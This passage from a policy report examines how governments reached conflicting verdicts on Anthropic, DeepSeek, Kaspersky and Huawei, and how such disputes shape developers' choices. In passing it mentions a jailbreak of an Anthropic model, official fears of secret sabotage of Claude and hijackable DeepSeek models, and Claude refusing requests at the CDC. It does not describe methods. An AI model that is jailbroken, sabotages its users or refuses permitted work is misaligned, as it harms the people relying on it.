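The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic had no legal force abroad, and no allied government appears to have copied it. At least two sought closer ties with the company. Australia signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic around the start of April 2026, covering research and joint safety evaluations. The Financial Times reported the same month that British officials were trying to persuade the company to expand in London. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model.

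Japan's AI Safety Institute had signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, and the designation gave the institute no legal reason to end the agreement. The European Commission held talks with the company in April about its models, including Mythos, which Anthropic was not yet offering in Europe. EU officials had cause to worry that hackers might use such a model to attack European computer networks, but they were not asking whether Anthropic might sabotage its customers.

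A government can cooperate with a company on testing because it thinks the company's products may be dangerous, so these contacts do not show that the governments involved reject the Pentagon's reasoning. Nor does a research agreement show that Australia's defence ministry would accept Anthropic's two restrictions in a weapons contract.

Allied governments had less reason than one might think to believe the restrictions protected them. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, an analysis for the University of Oxford, Rosen pointed out that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of foreigners. Anthropic fought to keep the restriction that protected Americans.

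Rosen saw a more practical difficulty for members of NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Some had built Claude into platforms and programmes they share with the Americans. The designation left them unsure whether they could keep using it there, how soon the US government might demand its removal and who would pay. The British defence ministry was exposed because it gets access to Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir's software.

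Rosen was writing about the Section 3252 designation, which Judge Lin has since struck down, but the Section 4713 exclusion raises a similar problem. The British ministry could still run Claude in a purely British system, but in a joint system the Pentagon could refuse to buy or connect to anything containing Claude. The ministry would then have to remove a product it had found no fault with or maintain a separate version. In practice, the ally that pays for most of a shared system will often decide which AI products all the partners can use in it.

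### What the June suspension changed

The Commerce Department's restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 affected foreign customers much more directly. Anthropic responded by suspending both models worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. Around 50 organisations had been using Mythos 5 to try to find security flaws before attackers did. They lost access because of a jailbreak of Fable 5, the consumer version. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the order.

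In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether dependence on American companies in health, education and security had become a critical vulnerability. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, did not directly address the security concern but said that Britain needed its own AI capabilities in areas where other countries could not do without British technology. MPs had heard a similar warning in April, after the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, reported that an American order could shut down services that the country's infrastructure depended on.

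This distrust differed from the Pentagon's. Hegseth doubted one company and could replace it with another. A British hospital trust that replaced Claude with an OpenAI model would still have an American supplier, and the Commerce Department could send that supplier the same order. A supplier has to obey the law of the country where it is based, however loyal it is to its customers. Australian officials had said much the same about DeepSeek and China.

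The two risks are not equal. American officials restricted access for a few weeks, and companies, journalists and courts could challenge them openly. A Chinese company that receives a secret demand for users' data can do much less about it. But an open, lawful order can interrupt a service as completely as a secret one, and that matters to customers who need uninterrupted access.

Downloaded weights are the best protection against a sudden withdrawal, since nobody can recall them. This gives Chinese open-weight models an advantage unrelated to price, which may appeal even to governments that ban DeepSeek's app. American developers also publish some open-weight models, such as gpt-oss, so a government need not choose a Chinese one. But the strongest American models, including those that Commerce restricted, are available only as services. A government that downloads a model also still depends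 on the developer for the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee noted reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

Few countries can afford to train a leading model. Sharinee Jagtiani of the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, suggested "managed interdependence", in which European countries support their own industries and buy from partners such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. A cheaper precaution is to design systems so that staff can switch between models, as Mary Mesaglio of the consultancy Gartner recommended to companies. Switching only helps if the second model comes from a different country or runs on the buyer's own machines.

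### Sorting the disagreements by cause

Data law explains less of the difference between countries than the headlines suggested. Italy and Germany applied the same regulation, and both objected to how DeepSeek handled data. South Korea applied its own law and also objected, but relented once DeepSeek changed its practices. Public access differed between the countries because the regulators had different powers and because DeepSeek cooperated with one regulator but at first defied another.

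Alliances and military threats explain why Taiwan and Australia cared so much about Chinese access to official data. They don't predict every verdict, since India has a border dispute with China and still chose to host the models. Indian officials apparently thought that keeping the data in India reduced the risk enough. Australia's ban covers the government's own systems, so it is compatible with India's decision.

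Officials have a reason to prefer conclusions that help their domestic industry. American politicians want American models to replace Chinese ones, and British officials wanted Anthropic's investment. These motives justify some caution about press releases, but they don't invalidate CAISI's measurements. They matter most where the evidence is ambiguous, such as on whether companies are becoming dangerously dependent on Chinese model weights.

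Grok is the clearest case of countries applying different content standards, but they disagreed less than it seemed, because no government defended the sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia considered the images serious enough to block the service first, while Britain and the EU chose to investigate, and American officials were buying Grok for other work.

Intended use explains the verdicts that seem strangest, in which one government both accepts and rejects the same developer. Taiwan bans DeepSeek from offices but lets universities run it on computers that hold no personal data. India kept chatbots away from its finance ministry's documents but wanted its researchers to have DeepSeek's model.

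Differences in evidence are the hardest cause for outsiders to assess. Australia acted on intelligence advice, and the House report has a classified annex. Australian officials and the House committee may have known something about DeepSeek that India's officials did not, or they may have been less willing to take a risk.

None of these pairs of national verdicts is clearly a true contradiction. The closest case concerns downloaded DeepSeek weights. The American civilian order excludes products built on DeepSeek even if they run on isolated American servers, while Taiwan accepts a similar arrangement for university research. If a US agency wanted the model for the same research on the same kind of computer, and Homeland Security refused it an exception on the same evidence, the two governments would give opposite answers to the same question. Governments could also truly contradict each other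 over Claude if the British defence ministry studied the Pentagon's reasons for excluding the model from a system and then judged it safe for that same system.

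## What happened when allies disagreed about Kaspersky and Huawei?

Governments argued about Kaspersky and Huawei for much longer than they have argued about DeepSeek (less than two years) or Claude (less than one), so we can see which governments changed their minds and why. The United States removed the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software from federal computers in 2017, but Belgium saw no reason to do the same. Huawei supplied British phone networks for years under an inspection scheme that American officials thought inadequate. In both cases many allies moved towards the American position, but rarely because anyone had found proof of spying.

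### Washington removes Kaspersky

An antivirus program must be able to read almost every file on a computer. It also sends suspicious files to its maker and constantly receives new instructions, so a spy who controlled it would need few other tools.

In the spring of 2017, members of Congress began asking about Kaspersky's links to Russian intelligence. At one hearing, Senator Marco Rubio asked the heads of six intelligence agencies whether they would install Kaspersky software on their own computers, and all six said no. In September, the Department of Homeland Security ordered most federal agencies to start removing Kaspersky products within 90 days. Judge David Tatel set out this history for the D.C. Circuit in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018). Jeanette Manfra, a department official, gave Congress three reasons for the order: some Kaspersky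 officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the intelligence agencies demand the company's help and intercept data crossing Russian networks, and antivirus software has very broad access to the computers it runs on.

Only the first reason concerned anything Kaspersky's people had done. Another witness explained that Russia could exploit the software by monitoring its traffic, without the company's willing cooperation. Officials could therefore believe Kaspersky was honest and still want to remove its software.

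In its lawsuit, Kaspersky (2018) pointed out that department officials had testified that there was no conclusive evidence it had ever helped anyone breach a government system. But in October 2017 American newspapers had reported that Russian hackers used Kaspersky's software to find secret files on the home computer of someone who worked for the National Security Agency. Kaspersky replied that its program had collected the files while detecting malware, and that its chief executive had ordered staff to delete them.

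Congress then barred every federal agency from using any Kaspersky product or service, starting in October 2018. The ban was in Section 1634 of the annual defence act, which President Trump signed in December 2017. Unlike the department's September order, the ban covered national security systems and products sold under other brands.

### Was the ban a punishment?

Kaspersky argued that Section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws. Section 1634 plainly named Kaspersky, so the D.C. Circuit only had to decide whether the law punished the company, a question it examined in three ways.

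The most important test is whether a law's burden is far out of proportion to its stated purpose. If it is, judges may infer that the purpose is a pretence. Kaspersky suggested several gentler options, such as a ban with an expiry date, an exemption if the company left Russia, or ordinary debarment. Tatel answered that debarment would have stopped new contracts but left software already installed at agencies, and that leaving Russia would only have replaced one heavy burden with another. He also rejected the complaint that Congress had singled Kaspersky out, because no other company had been the subject of such warnings.

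The court next compared the law with historical punishments, such as banishment or exclusion from a profession. Kaspersky said that Congress had branded it disloyal. Tatel thought such a brand hurts people much more than corporations, and described the ban as "no more than a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". Finally, the judges looked for evidence that Congress wanted to punish Kaspersky. The company offered a few public statements by Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who had proposed the ban, but she had talked about protecting government computers.

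Kaspersky lost its challenge to the broader law in November 2018. Its separate challenge to the department's order also failed, because striking down the order would have achieved nothing while the law remained. The court never decided whether Kaspersky had spied for Russia. It looked at the testimony only to see what Congress had been told, and held that Congress did not have to wait until it could prove harm.

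### "No evidence" in Brussels

The Dutch government announced on 14 May 2018 that it would phase out Kaspersky's antivirus software as a precaution. According to the technology magazine Computable, the justice minister, Ferdinand Grapperhaus, cited Russian laws that require companies to assist the intelligence services. More than a year later, ministers told the lower house of parliament that they could not yet confirm that the software was gone from government systems. They had sent departments a questionnaire to find out.

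Belgium faced much the same question but reached the opposite conclusion. Prime Minister Charles Michel told parliament that the country's cybersecurity centre saw no reason to phase out Kaspersky, because no objective technical information or independent study showed that its software was malicious. The centre knew the company fairly well, having announced a joint campaign against ransomware with Kaspersky and the Belgian police in April 2017, according to news.belgium.be's *La Belgique passe à la vitesse supérieure* (2017). Brecht Vermeulen, who chaired the parliamentary committee on home affairs, warned against being naive about allies too, citing the 2013 hacking of the Belgian telephone company Belgacom and American eavesdropping on Angela Merkel.

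In June 2018, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution that called Kaspersky's software "malicious". The vote was 476 to 151, according to Security Affairs. Gerolf Annemans, a Belgian member, asked the European Commission what supported that word, and in April 2019 the Commission replied that it was "not in possession of any evidence" of problems with the products. Kaspersky publicised this answer widely. But the Commission also said it had not commissioned any reports on the subject, according to SecurityWeek's *European Commission*, so its lack of evidence tells us little about the products. The Commission added that member states could exclude companies on national security grounds, as Infosecurity Magazine's *EU* noted.

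The Belgian centre was asked about Kaspersky's software and found nothing wrong with it. Dutch ministers were worried about what Russian officials might one day order the company to do, and that worry remained even if the software had no faults. The Dutch and the Belgians did not really contradict each other on the facts, but they disagreed about whether the software itself or the risk of future orders should decide the matter.

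### Why opening the code did not help

Kaspersky began its Global Transparency Initiative in October 2017. It moved the processing of Western users' data to Switzerland, paid for outside audits, and opened centres where governments and customers could inspect its source code, the instructions programmers write to create software. Kaspersky (2019) credited these steps for the Commission's answer.

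| What Kaspersky did | The danger it reduced | The danger that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Processed Western users' data in Switzerland | Russian agencies intercepting data in Russia | Pressure on staff and managers in Moscow |
| Let outsiders inspect its source code | A backdoor in the version they inspected | A harmful change in a later update |
| Hired auditors to examine how it makes and releases updates | Careless work, or tampering by a single employee | A state order that the whole company has to obey |

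In letters published in the Bundestag's lobbying register as *Kaspersky-Warnung*, Jochen Michels, Kaspersky's head of public affairs in Europe, described an audit covering the year to July 2025. The audit found that the company's system for testing and releasing antivirus updates was secure against manipulation. Michels also cited a study for the Tyrolean chamber of commerce in which Kaspersky matched or beat the industry benchmark on 57 of 60 criteria, the best result of any company examined.

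These are good reasons to think Kaspersky is a competent company that normally follows its own rules, but they don't show what it would do if the Russian state told it to break them. Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI (2022), also pointed out that antivirus software keeps an encrypted connection to its maker's servers, and the customer cannot check what passes through it. Inspecting the source code does not solve this. Customers can't realistically refuse updates either, because antivirus software that can't detect the latest viruses is of little use.

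In October 2026, Kaspersky's customer portal, VPN and password manager stopped working properly around the world, at about the time Ukrainian drone attacks disrupted Russian data centres. WinFuture's *Probleme mit Kaspersky-Diensten nach Drohnenangriffen in Russland* (2026) reports that nobody has confirmed a connection and it is unclear whether Kaspersky still depends on computers in Russia. Kaspersky blamed technical problems and said the virus protection on customers' machines kept working. If the two were connected, moving the data to Switzerland had not made the company as independent of Russia as its customers may have supposed.

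### Germany changes its mind

In 2019, Annemans had cited Germany as one of the countries that had no problem with Kaspersky. On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the BSI advised everyone to replace the company's antivirus products. It reasoned that a Russian company might attack its customers itself, be forced to do so, or become a tool for spies without knowing it. This was a warning, not a ban, and the agency told businesses to install a replacement before switching off the Kaspersky software.

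Kaspersky (2022) called the decision political. Internal files that Bavarian journalists obtained partly support this. BornCity's *Some insights about the warning of German BSI against Kaspersky antivirus software* reports that officials did not decide on technical grounds alone, that the interior ministry was involved, and that Kaspersky got three hours to comment on the draft. By law the agency is supposed to act on scientific and technical findings, but Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a law professor who read the files, thought it had started with the conclusion and worked backwards.

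On 1 April a Cologne court refused to suspend the warning, and on 28 April the higher administrative court in Münster agreed. BornCity's *OLG court ruling* reports that the Münster judges did not consider the warning politically motivated, and B2B Cyber Security's *Kaspersky vs. BSI* explains that they saw sufficient indications of a security risk. In June the constitutional court declined to hear Kaspersky because the company first had to bring a full case in the ordinary courts, according to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2022). These were all urgent proceedings, where judges examine the evidence only briefly. heise online's *Kaspersky* found that the company had still not brought the full case by February 2026.

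It has tried lobbying instead. German law now requires the agency to take down a warning after six months unless there are still sufficient signs of danger. Michels argued that four years of war had passed without any incident involving the software. He also quoted minutes of a meeting on 8 December 2025, at which the agency's leaders kept the warning. By his account, the responsible department had proposed removing it. One official there said that withdrawing the warning would raise doubts for no reason.

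That is a poor argument for keeping a warning, since it would justify keeping any warning forever. The agency's better argument is that the facts behind the original decision have not changed. Russia is still at war, and Kaspersky's headquarters are still in Moscow. Four quiet years are some evidence in Kaspersky's favor, but a state that could turn antivirus software into a weapon would probably save it for an emergency. Meanwhile, Kaspersky has lost about 80% of its German business because of the warning, according to a Spiegel report cited in bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Kaspersky fights Western sanctions* (2026). In *Konkretisierung der Rolle des BSI sowie der Warnbefugnis des BSI* (2024), Kaspersky also proposes that parliament limit such warnings to flaws that a software patch can fix, which would rule out warnings based on the country where a company is located.

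### The American sales ban

On 20 June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus and cybersecurity products to anyone in the United States, not just the government. The *Final Determination* by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was the first final ban issued under a 2019 executive order on foreign technology. New sales had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September. The bureau found that the products "can be used strategically to cause harm" (quoted in Fenwick's *BIS Prohibits Transactions with Kaspersky Lab in Its First Final ICTS Determination*, 2024). Kaspersky had offered to let an independent party verify its products, but the department did not think that would be enough. The company began closing its American business that July.

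In 2018 Tatel stressed that private customers could still buy Kaspersky's products, one of his reasons for finding the federal ban reasonable. The 2024 decision took that freedom away, so it is much harder to describe as the government simply choosing a different supplier.

Other governments have moved closer to the American view without adopting all of it. Italy and Romania restricted Russian antivirus software in their public sectors in 2022, Canada removed Kaspersky from government phones in October 2023, and Australia ordered it off all federal systems in February 2025. After the American decision, heise online's *BSI* reported that Germany was keeping its warning but had ruled out a sales ban. Michels says that Spain's national cryptology centre lists two types of Kaspersky product in its catalogue at the "high" security level, which would mean that the Spanish state still recommends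 software that cannot legally be sold in the United States.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine did most to bring these governments into agreement about Kaspersky. Germany, Italy and Romania all acted in the ten months after it, and Germany's BSI cited the war as its reason. No government published proof that Kaspersky had attacked a customer. American pressure probably helped, but it had been just as strong in 2018, when it did not change Belgium's or Germany's position.

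### Britain opens Huawei's code

In Huawei's case, the British government did investigate for years, and it published much of what it found. Huawei had been selling equipment to the telephone company BT since the mid-2000s. In 2010 Huawei and the government set up an evaluation centre in Banbury to examine the products used in Britain. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who had to hold British security clearances. From 2014 an oversight board supervised the work and reported on it every year. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired the board.

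The engineers in Banbury read Huawei's source code, tested its equipment for weaknesses and told Huawei and the network operators what they had found. The hardest part was proving that the software in phone masts had been built from the source code they had read. Source code has to be translated into machine code before a computer can run it. The usual proof is to repeat the translation and check that the result is identical to the machine code in the equipment. Huawei's process for building its software was so disorderly that the centre could not do this for most products.

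The board's early reports were fairly reassuring, but in 2018 it said for the first time that it could give only "limited assurance" about the risks to national security. The 2019 report was harsher. In one release of the software for a 4G base station, inspectors found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies from 14 versions. Some of the versions were old and had publicly known flaws. To fix a flaw in OpenSSL, a programmer would have had to find every copy. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, but the board replied that it had seen nothing yet to make it confident of success.

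The same report said that the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the defects were the result of Chinese state interference. Newspapers tended to quote either the defects or the finding about interference, but bad engineering and sabotage are separate problems. Bad engineering leaves weaknesses that anyone can exploit, including Russian hackers and ordinary criminals, and the remedy is to write better code. If a supplier deliberately leaves a weakness for a particular party to use, improving its engineering would only make the sabotage harder to find.

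Careless flaws are hard to tell from deliberate ones in practice. A clever saboteur would make a backdoor look like a careless mistake, and in a product with hundreds of such mistakes, one more would be easy to miss. The inspectors could say that the flaws looked like ordinary sloppiness, but they could not promise that every flaw was innocent or that the next version would contain only innocent ones. Still, it should count a little in Huawei's favour that expert inspectors with unusual access found no sign of state sabotage in about a decade.

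### From a cap to a ban in six months

American officials had been urging allies to avoid Huawei since at least 2018. Through Section 889, Congress had already stopped federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment. Agence Europe's *Commission asked to explain its relationship with Huawei* (2019) describes the Commission as "rather evasive" when a member of the European Parliament asked about reports that American officials had urged at least two member states to avoid the company. Washington also warned that it might share less intelligence with countries that used Huawei.

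Britain's government decided on 28 January 2020 to let Huawei stay in the country's telecoms networks, within limits. As a "high risk vendor", it could not supply the core of a 5G network, where the most sensitive functions are, or equipment near nuclear sites and military bases. It could supply up to 35% of the rest, mainly masts and antennas. Officials had considered Chinese law and Huawei's poor engineering. They also worried about depending on too few suppliers, because without Huawei operators would have had to rely almost entirely on Nokia and Ericsson.

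On 15 May the US Commerce Department changed its export rules to require foreign factories that used American tools or software to get a US licence before making chips that Huawei had designed. Nearly all advanced chip factories use such tools, so Huawei would have to redesign its products around chips from somewhere else. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the risk from future Huawei equipment. On 14 July the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, told parliament that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and had to remove what they had by the end of 2027. He estimated that the year's decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

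The government gave the American chip rule as its reason for changing its decision, and the timing is consistent with that. Nobody had discovered a backdoor. The evidence about Huawei's engineering had been getting worse since 2018, but ministers already knew that when they let the company stay in January. There was also political pressure at home. In March, 38 Conservative members of parliament had rebelled to demand a complete ban, and Britain's view of China had worsened after Beijing imposed a new security law on Hong Kong at the end of June.

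Pressure from an ally therefore worked, but indirectly. Washington had failed to persuade the British that Huawei was dangerous, so it changed the product until Britain's own experts could not vouch for it. Their technical reasoning was honest, but it explains the ban on new purchases much better than it explains why operators had to remove 5G equipment that contained the old chips and that Banbury had been examining all along. Ministers presumably also wanted to end the quarrel with Washington and their own party.

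### Spain's wiretaps and the EU's rules

Allies still disagreed about Huawei in 2025. In July the Spanish press reported that Spain's interior ministry had awarded contracts worth €12.3 million for Huawei equipment that stores recordings from judge-authorised wiretaps. The ministry said there was no security risk. The chairmen of the two US congressional intelligence committees, Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, asked the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, to review what intelligence the United States shared with Spain.

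Unlike a phone mast, storage can be kept on an isolated network that is difficult for anyone in China to reach, and Spanish officials could reasonably consider that protection enough. But a list of people the police are wiretapping is valuable to any foreign spy service, and other storage suppliers were available. The American threat was also easier to justify here than over consumer phones, since information from an American agency might lead to a Spanish wiretap. At the end of August the Spanish government cancelled a separate €10 million contract for Huawei equipment in a network that serves universities and research centres, citing strategic autonomy but no new technical finding.

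The EU has so far left such decisions to its members. In January 2020 they agreed on a "toolbox" of recommended measures for 5G, including restrictions on high-risk suppliers. By June 2023 only ten countries had restricted particular suppliers, and the Commission said that Huawei and ZTE presented materially higher risks than their competitors. Germany had preferred technical tests for all suppliers in 2019, but in July 2024 it agreed with its operators that they would remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. The deadline for Chinese software that manages the antennas is 2029.

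In January 2026 the Commission proposed to make such restrictions compulsory. Its revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would allow the Union to identify countries that pose a serious risk and to restrict their suppliers in 18 critical sectors. Mobile operators would have three years to remove a supplier's key components once it was listed. The European Parliament and the member states have to approve the law before it takes effect. A government such as Spain's would then have less freedom to judge suppliers for itself, even if its engineers were satisfied.

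### What carries over to AI developers

The arguments about Kaspersky and Huawei were mainly about a foreign state's power over a supplier. They apply fairly directly to DeepSeek's app but poorly to Anthropic in the United States, because the only government that could secretly compel the company is the one complaining about it. A European ministry that buys Claude is more like a Kaspersky customer, though an American supplier can fight an order in court.

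Tatel's ruling gives the Pentagon some support, because it allows a government to act on a reasonable fear before any harm occurs and does not require the mildest measure a supplier can think of. But Congress held public hearings about Kaspersky, with expert witnesses, and the statute controlled only the government's own use. Hegseth went well beyond that when he tried to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Section 4713 also requires a finding about less intrusive measures, which the Constitution's rule on bills of attainder does not.

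Code inspection carries over least well to AI. The engineers in Banbury could read Huawei's source code and count the copies of OpenSSL in it. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, although interpretability researchers are trying to work out what goes on inside models. Opening the weights to inspectors would therefore reassure a buyer less than opening source code, which itself did not reassure many governments.

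Checking that the right product has been installed is much easier with a model. A buyer can compute a short fingerprint of the file containing the weights and compare it with the fingerprint of the version that passed the tests. If they match, the two files are almost certainly identical, which is what Banbury struggled to establish for Huawei's software. The buyer can also keep using the tested version. An antivirus program is nearly useless after a few weeks without updates, but an unchanged language model can go on summarising documents as well as it did on the first day. It will fall behind newer models, as the D.C. Circuit pointed out, but an agency has time to test a replacement.

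An ally can also do less by cutting off supplies to DeepSeek than it could with Huawei. Huawei's customers needed new equipment, spare parts and updates, so restricting its chip supply changed the product they would receive. Chip restrictions could delay DeepSeek's next model or make it worse, but they would not change a copy that had already been downloaded. A government that had tested that copy and was satisfied with it would have no new technical reason to change its verdict.

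The British distinction between bad engineering and sabotage is just as useful for AI models. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model was vulnerable to hijacking, which is a good reason not to let the model handle government email but isn't evidence that anyone in China made it vulnerable on purpose. Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were different because Anthropic deliberately trains its models to refuse some requests, though it had no hostile aim.

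## How do conflicting verdicts change what AI developers do?

Anthropic could have signed the contract that the Pentagon put in front of it, whereas Kaspersky could not change its Russian origins. Other AI developers will face similar demands, and their answers will depend partly on what they would lose by refusing and how far another government's approval would make up for that loss. A simple calculation shows how these factors combine, and the events of 2026 give some idea of how realistic it is.

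### The choice in numbers

Suppose a defence ministry asks a developer to drop a safety restriction. If the developer accepts, it earns a profit of C from the contract. If it refuses, it loses the contract, and there is a probability p that the ministry will also designate it a supply chain risk, costing it a further L in lost business. On average, that risk costs p × L. But refusing also brings in B, the value of the customers, staff and other governments that prefer a developer with the restriction. Refusing pays better when

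B − pL > C

The figures in this example are illustrative, in millions of dollars a year. The contract is worth 100, the restriction attracts 250, a designation would cost 1,000, and a developer that refuses has a 30% chance of being designated.

| Situation | Accept | Refuse | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat of designation | 100 | 250 | Refuse |
| 30% chance of designation | 100 | 250 − 300 = −50 | Accept |
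| The same, but a second government buys 80 more because of the restriction | 100 | 330 − 300 = 30 | Accept |
| The same, but the second government's approval also halves the cost of a designation | 100 | 330 − 150 = 180 | Refuse |

With only one government involved, the threat changes the developer's choice once p rises above 15%. The second government's purchases are too small to change it back, but its opinion has more effect because private customers take it into account. A bank that uses a model to draft letters can't check whether the ministry is right about sabotage, but a favourable verdict from another government gives the bank's lawyers a reason to let it keep buying.

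A benefit gives a developer reason to keep a restriction only if it depends on that restriction. California would probably have bought Claude at half price even if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's terms, so most of that revenue should not count as a benefit of refusing them.

### Does spending on security prevent a ban?

The same developer could spend $20 million a year on better security, such as stricter controls on who can access a model's weights. If officials judge suppliers by their security, this might cut the chance of a designation from 30% to 10%. The expected loss would fall from $300 million to $100 million, leaving the developer $180 million better off after the security spending. If officials mostly judge suppliers by their political relations with the government, the same spending might cut the chance only to 29%, which would reduce the expected loss by $10 million, half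 of what the developer spent.

If better security did not improve the government's verdict, an AI developer would have one less reason to pay for it, and hiring a lobbyist might protect the developer more than hiring another security engineer. The developer would still have other reasons to spend money on security, because hackers are a threat whatever the government thinks, large customers ask about security, and a cloud service for sensitive federal data cannot be sold without certification.

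Anthropic's experience partly fits the political version. The company had passed the Pentagon's vetting and held high cloud certifications, but neither protected it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei told staff in a leaked message that the Pentagon was hostile because Anthropic had failed to support President Trump, supported AI regulation and refused to give up its red lines. Amodei was not a neutral observer, but a developer's spending depends on what its managers believe, and none of his three explanations was about security.

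Technical work can still win over officials whose complaints are technical. The Commerce Department lifted its June restrictions after Anthropic worked on a remedy for jailbreaks, and South Korea let DeepSeek's app back after the company changed how it handled data. Developers have less incentive to do such work when officials object to their terms, attitude or home country.

### Where the arithmetic fails

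The table assumes that a developer that signs won't be designated. The government's lawyers undermined that assumption when they told Judge Lin that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. If a developer that signs still has a 20% chance of being designated, accepting is worth 100 − 200 = −100, which is worse than the −50 from refusing. A ministry's threat is therefore less effective if the ministry would distrust a supplier even after it signed.

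The model also treats the developer as caring only about money. Anthropic told the court that dropping the restrictions "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". After Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February, p was close to 100%, which in the example would make refusing worth 250 − 1,000 = −750. Anthropic refused anyway, so it must have valued the restrictions very highly or expected a court to reduce the damage, and probably both.

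How much a developer loses from a designation (L) depends a good deal on the courts. Lin suspended the broadest measures four weeks after Hegseth's post. A designation that lasts a month costs a developer much less than one that lasts a year, although some customers will not come back. A developer deciding today also has to guess whether the D.C. Circuit's September ruling will survive. If the full court rehears the case, as Morse expects, the threat could become much weaker.

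The table includes only two choices, but a developer can also accept the ministry's term and negotiate softer safeguards around it. If this kept even 100 of the 250 that the restriction attracts, the developer would earn 200 without a dispute, more than it would earn by accepting the term outright.

### What the designation cost Anthropic

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, its head of public sector sales, Thiyagu Ramasamy, and its chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, made sworn statements about the damage when the company sued in March. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists their figures, some of which describe past events and some of which are forecasts.

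| Business affected | Amount | Documented or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A partner replaced Claude in a Food and Drug Administration project | Over $100 million in expected sales | The switch had happened; the sales were an estimate |
| A financial technology customer reduced its contract | From $10 million to $5 million | Had happened |
| Another customer paused a contract | $15 million | Had happened |
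| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million | Disrupted, outcome unknown |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million a year | Predicted |
| All public sector business expected in 2026 | Over $500 million a year | Predicted to shrink or disappear if defence contractors left |
| Anthropic's total revenue in 2026 | "Multiple billions" | Predicted |

A financial technology company told Anthropic that the "situation" with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit to spending more on Claude. More than 100 business customers made worried inquiries, though these did not necessarily lead to lost sales.

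Anthropic was already large when it sued. Its revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year in early March, up from $9 billion in late December, according to the law firm Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2026). The Pentagon contracts in the table come to less than 1% of that, while a loss of even $2 billion, the least that "multiple billions" could mean, would be about 10%. Most of the predicted damage would therefore have come from other customers, including many with no legal duty to drop Claude. Rao allowed for this in the forecast by "adjusting for how likely any given customer is to take a maximal reading" of the government's actions, which is much the same as calculating p × L for each customer.

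The gap between those percentages also helps explain why the D.C. Circuit called the financial risk "relatively contained" in April. By then Lin had suspended Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, and the appeals court was considering only the Section 4713 designation. The executives had described what would happen if all the measures stayed in force.

Anthropic kept growing, mostly because companies were using Claude to write software. It announced in April that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year. That rules out a collapse in the first weeks, but it doesn't show that the executives were wrong, because their forecast assumed that nobody would stop the government, and Lin did. Sales might also have grown faster without the dispute. A loss of a few hundred million dollars would be hard to see in a total rising that quickly.

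The dispute also brought Anthropic some customers. Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States the day after Trump's post. But downloads of a free app are a poor measure of revenue, and nobody has published an estimate of how much the publicity brought in.

### Microsoft, Google and Amazon

The large cloud companies had to decide quickly what the designation meant. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell Claude to their own customers and work for the Pentagon. If they had taken Hegseth's post literally, they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic might have lost the rented servers it depends on to train and run its models.

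By 6 March, all three had told customers that Claude would remain available for work unconnected with the Pentagon. Microsoft also filed a brief in California supporting Anthropic. A few days later, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) likewise advised that the contract clauses did not stop a contractor from doing business with Anthropic or using Claude outside its defence work.

These companies had a financial interest in reading the ban narrowly, because Amazon and Google already owned shares in Anthropic and Microsoft had agreed to invest. But they also stood to lose Pentagon business if they were wrong, which made their statements more persuasive to nervous customers. The three companies reduced L by telling customers that the ban was narrower than it sounded, as the second government does in the last row of the model's table.

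### What the rivals signed

Anthropic's main competitors all accepted some version of the "any lawful use" term, but they did not all give up the same things.

| Developer | Accepted the term? | Safeguards it kept |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes, in February 2026 | None that it has made public |
| OpenAI | Yes, on 27 February 2026 | Clauses on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and control over its own safety software |
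| Google | Yes, according to press reports in April 2026 | Reportedly, a statement that its AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight |
| Anthropic | No | Its two restrictions |

OpenAI published part of its contract, which bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where the law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism from users and some of its staff, OpenAI added a clause on 2 March against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI's head of robotics hardware, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal a few days later.

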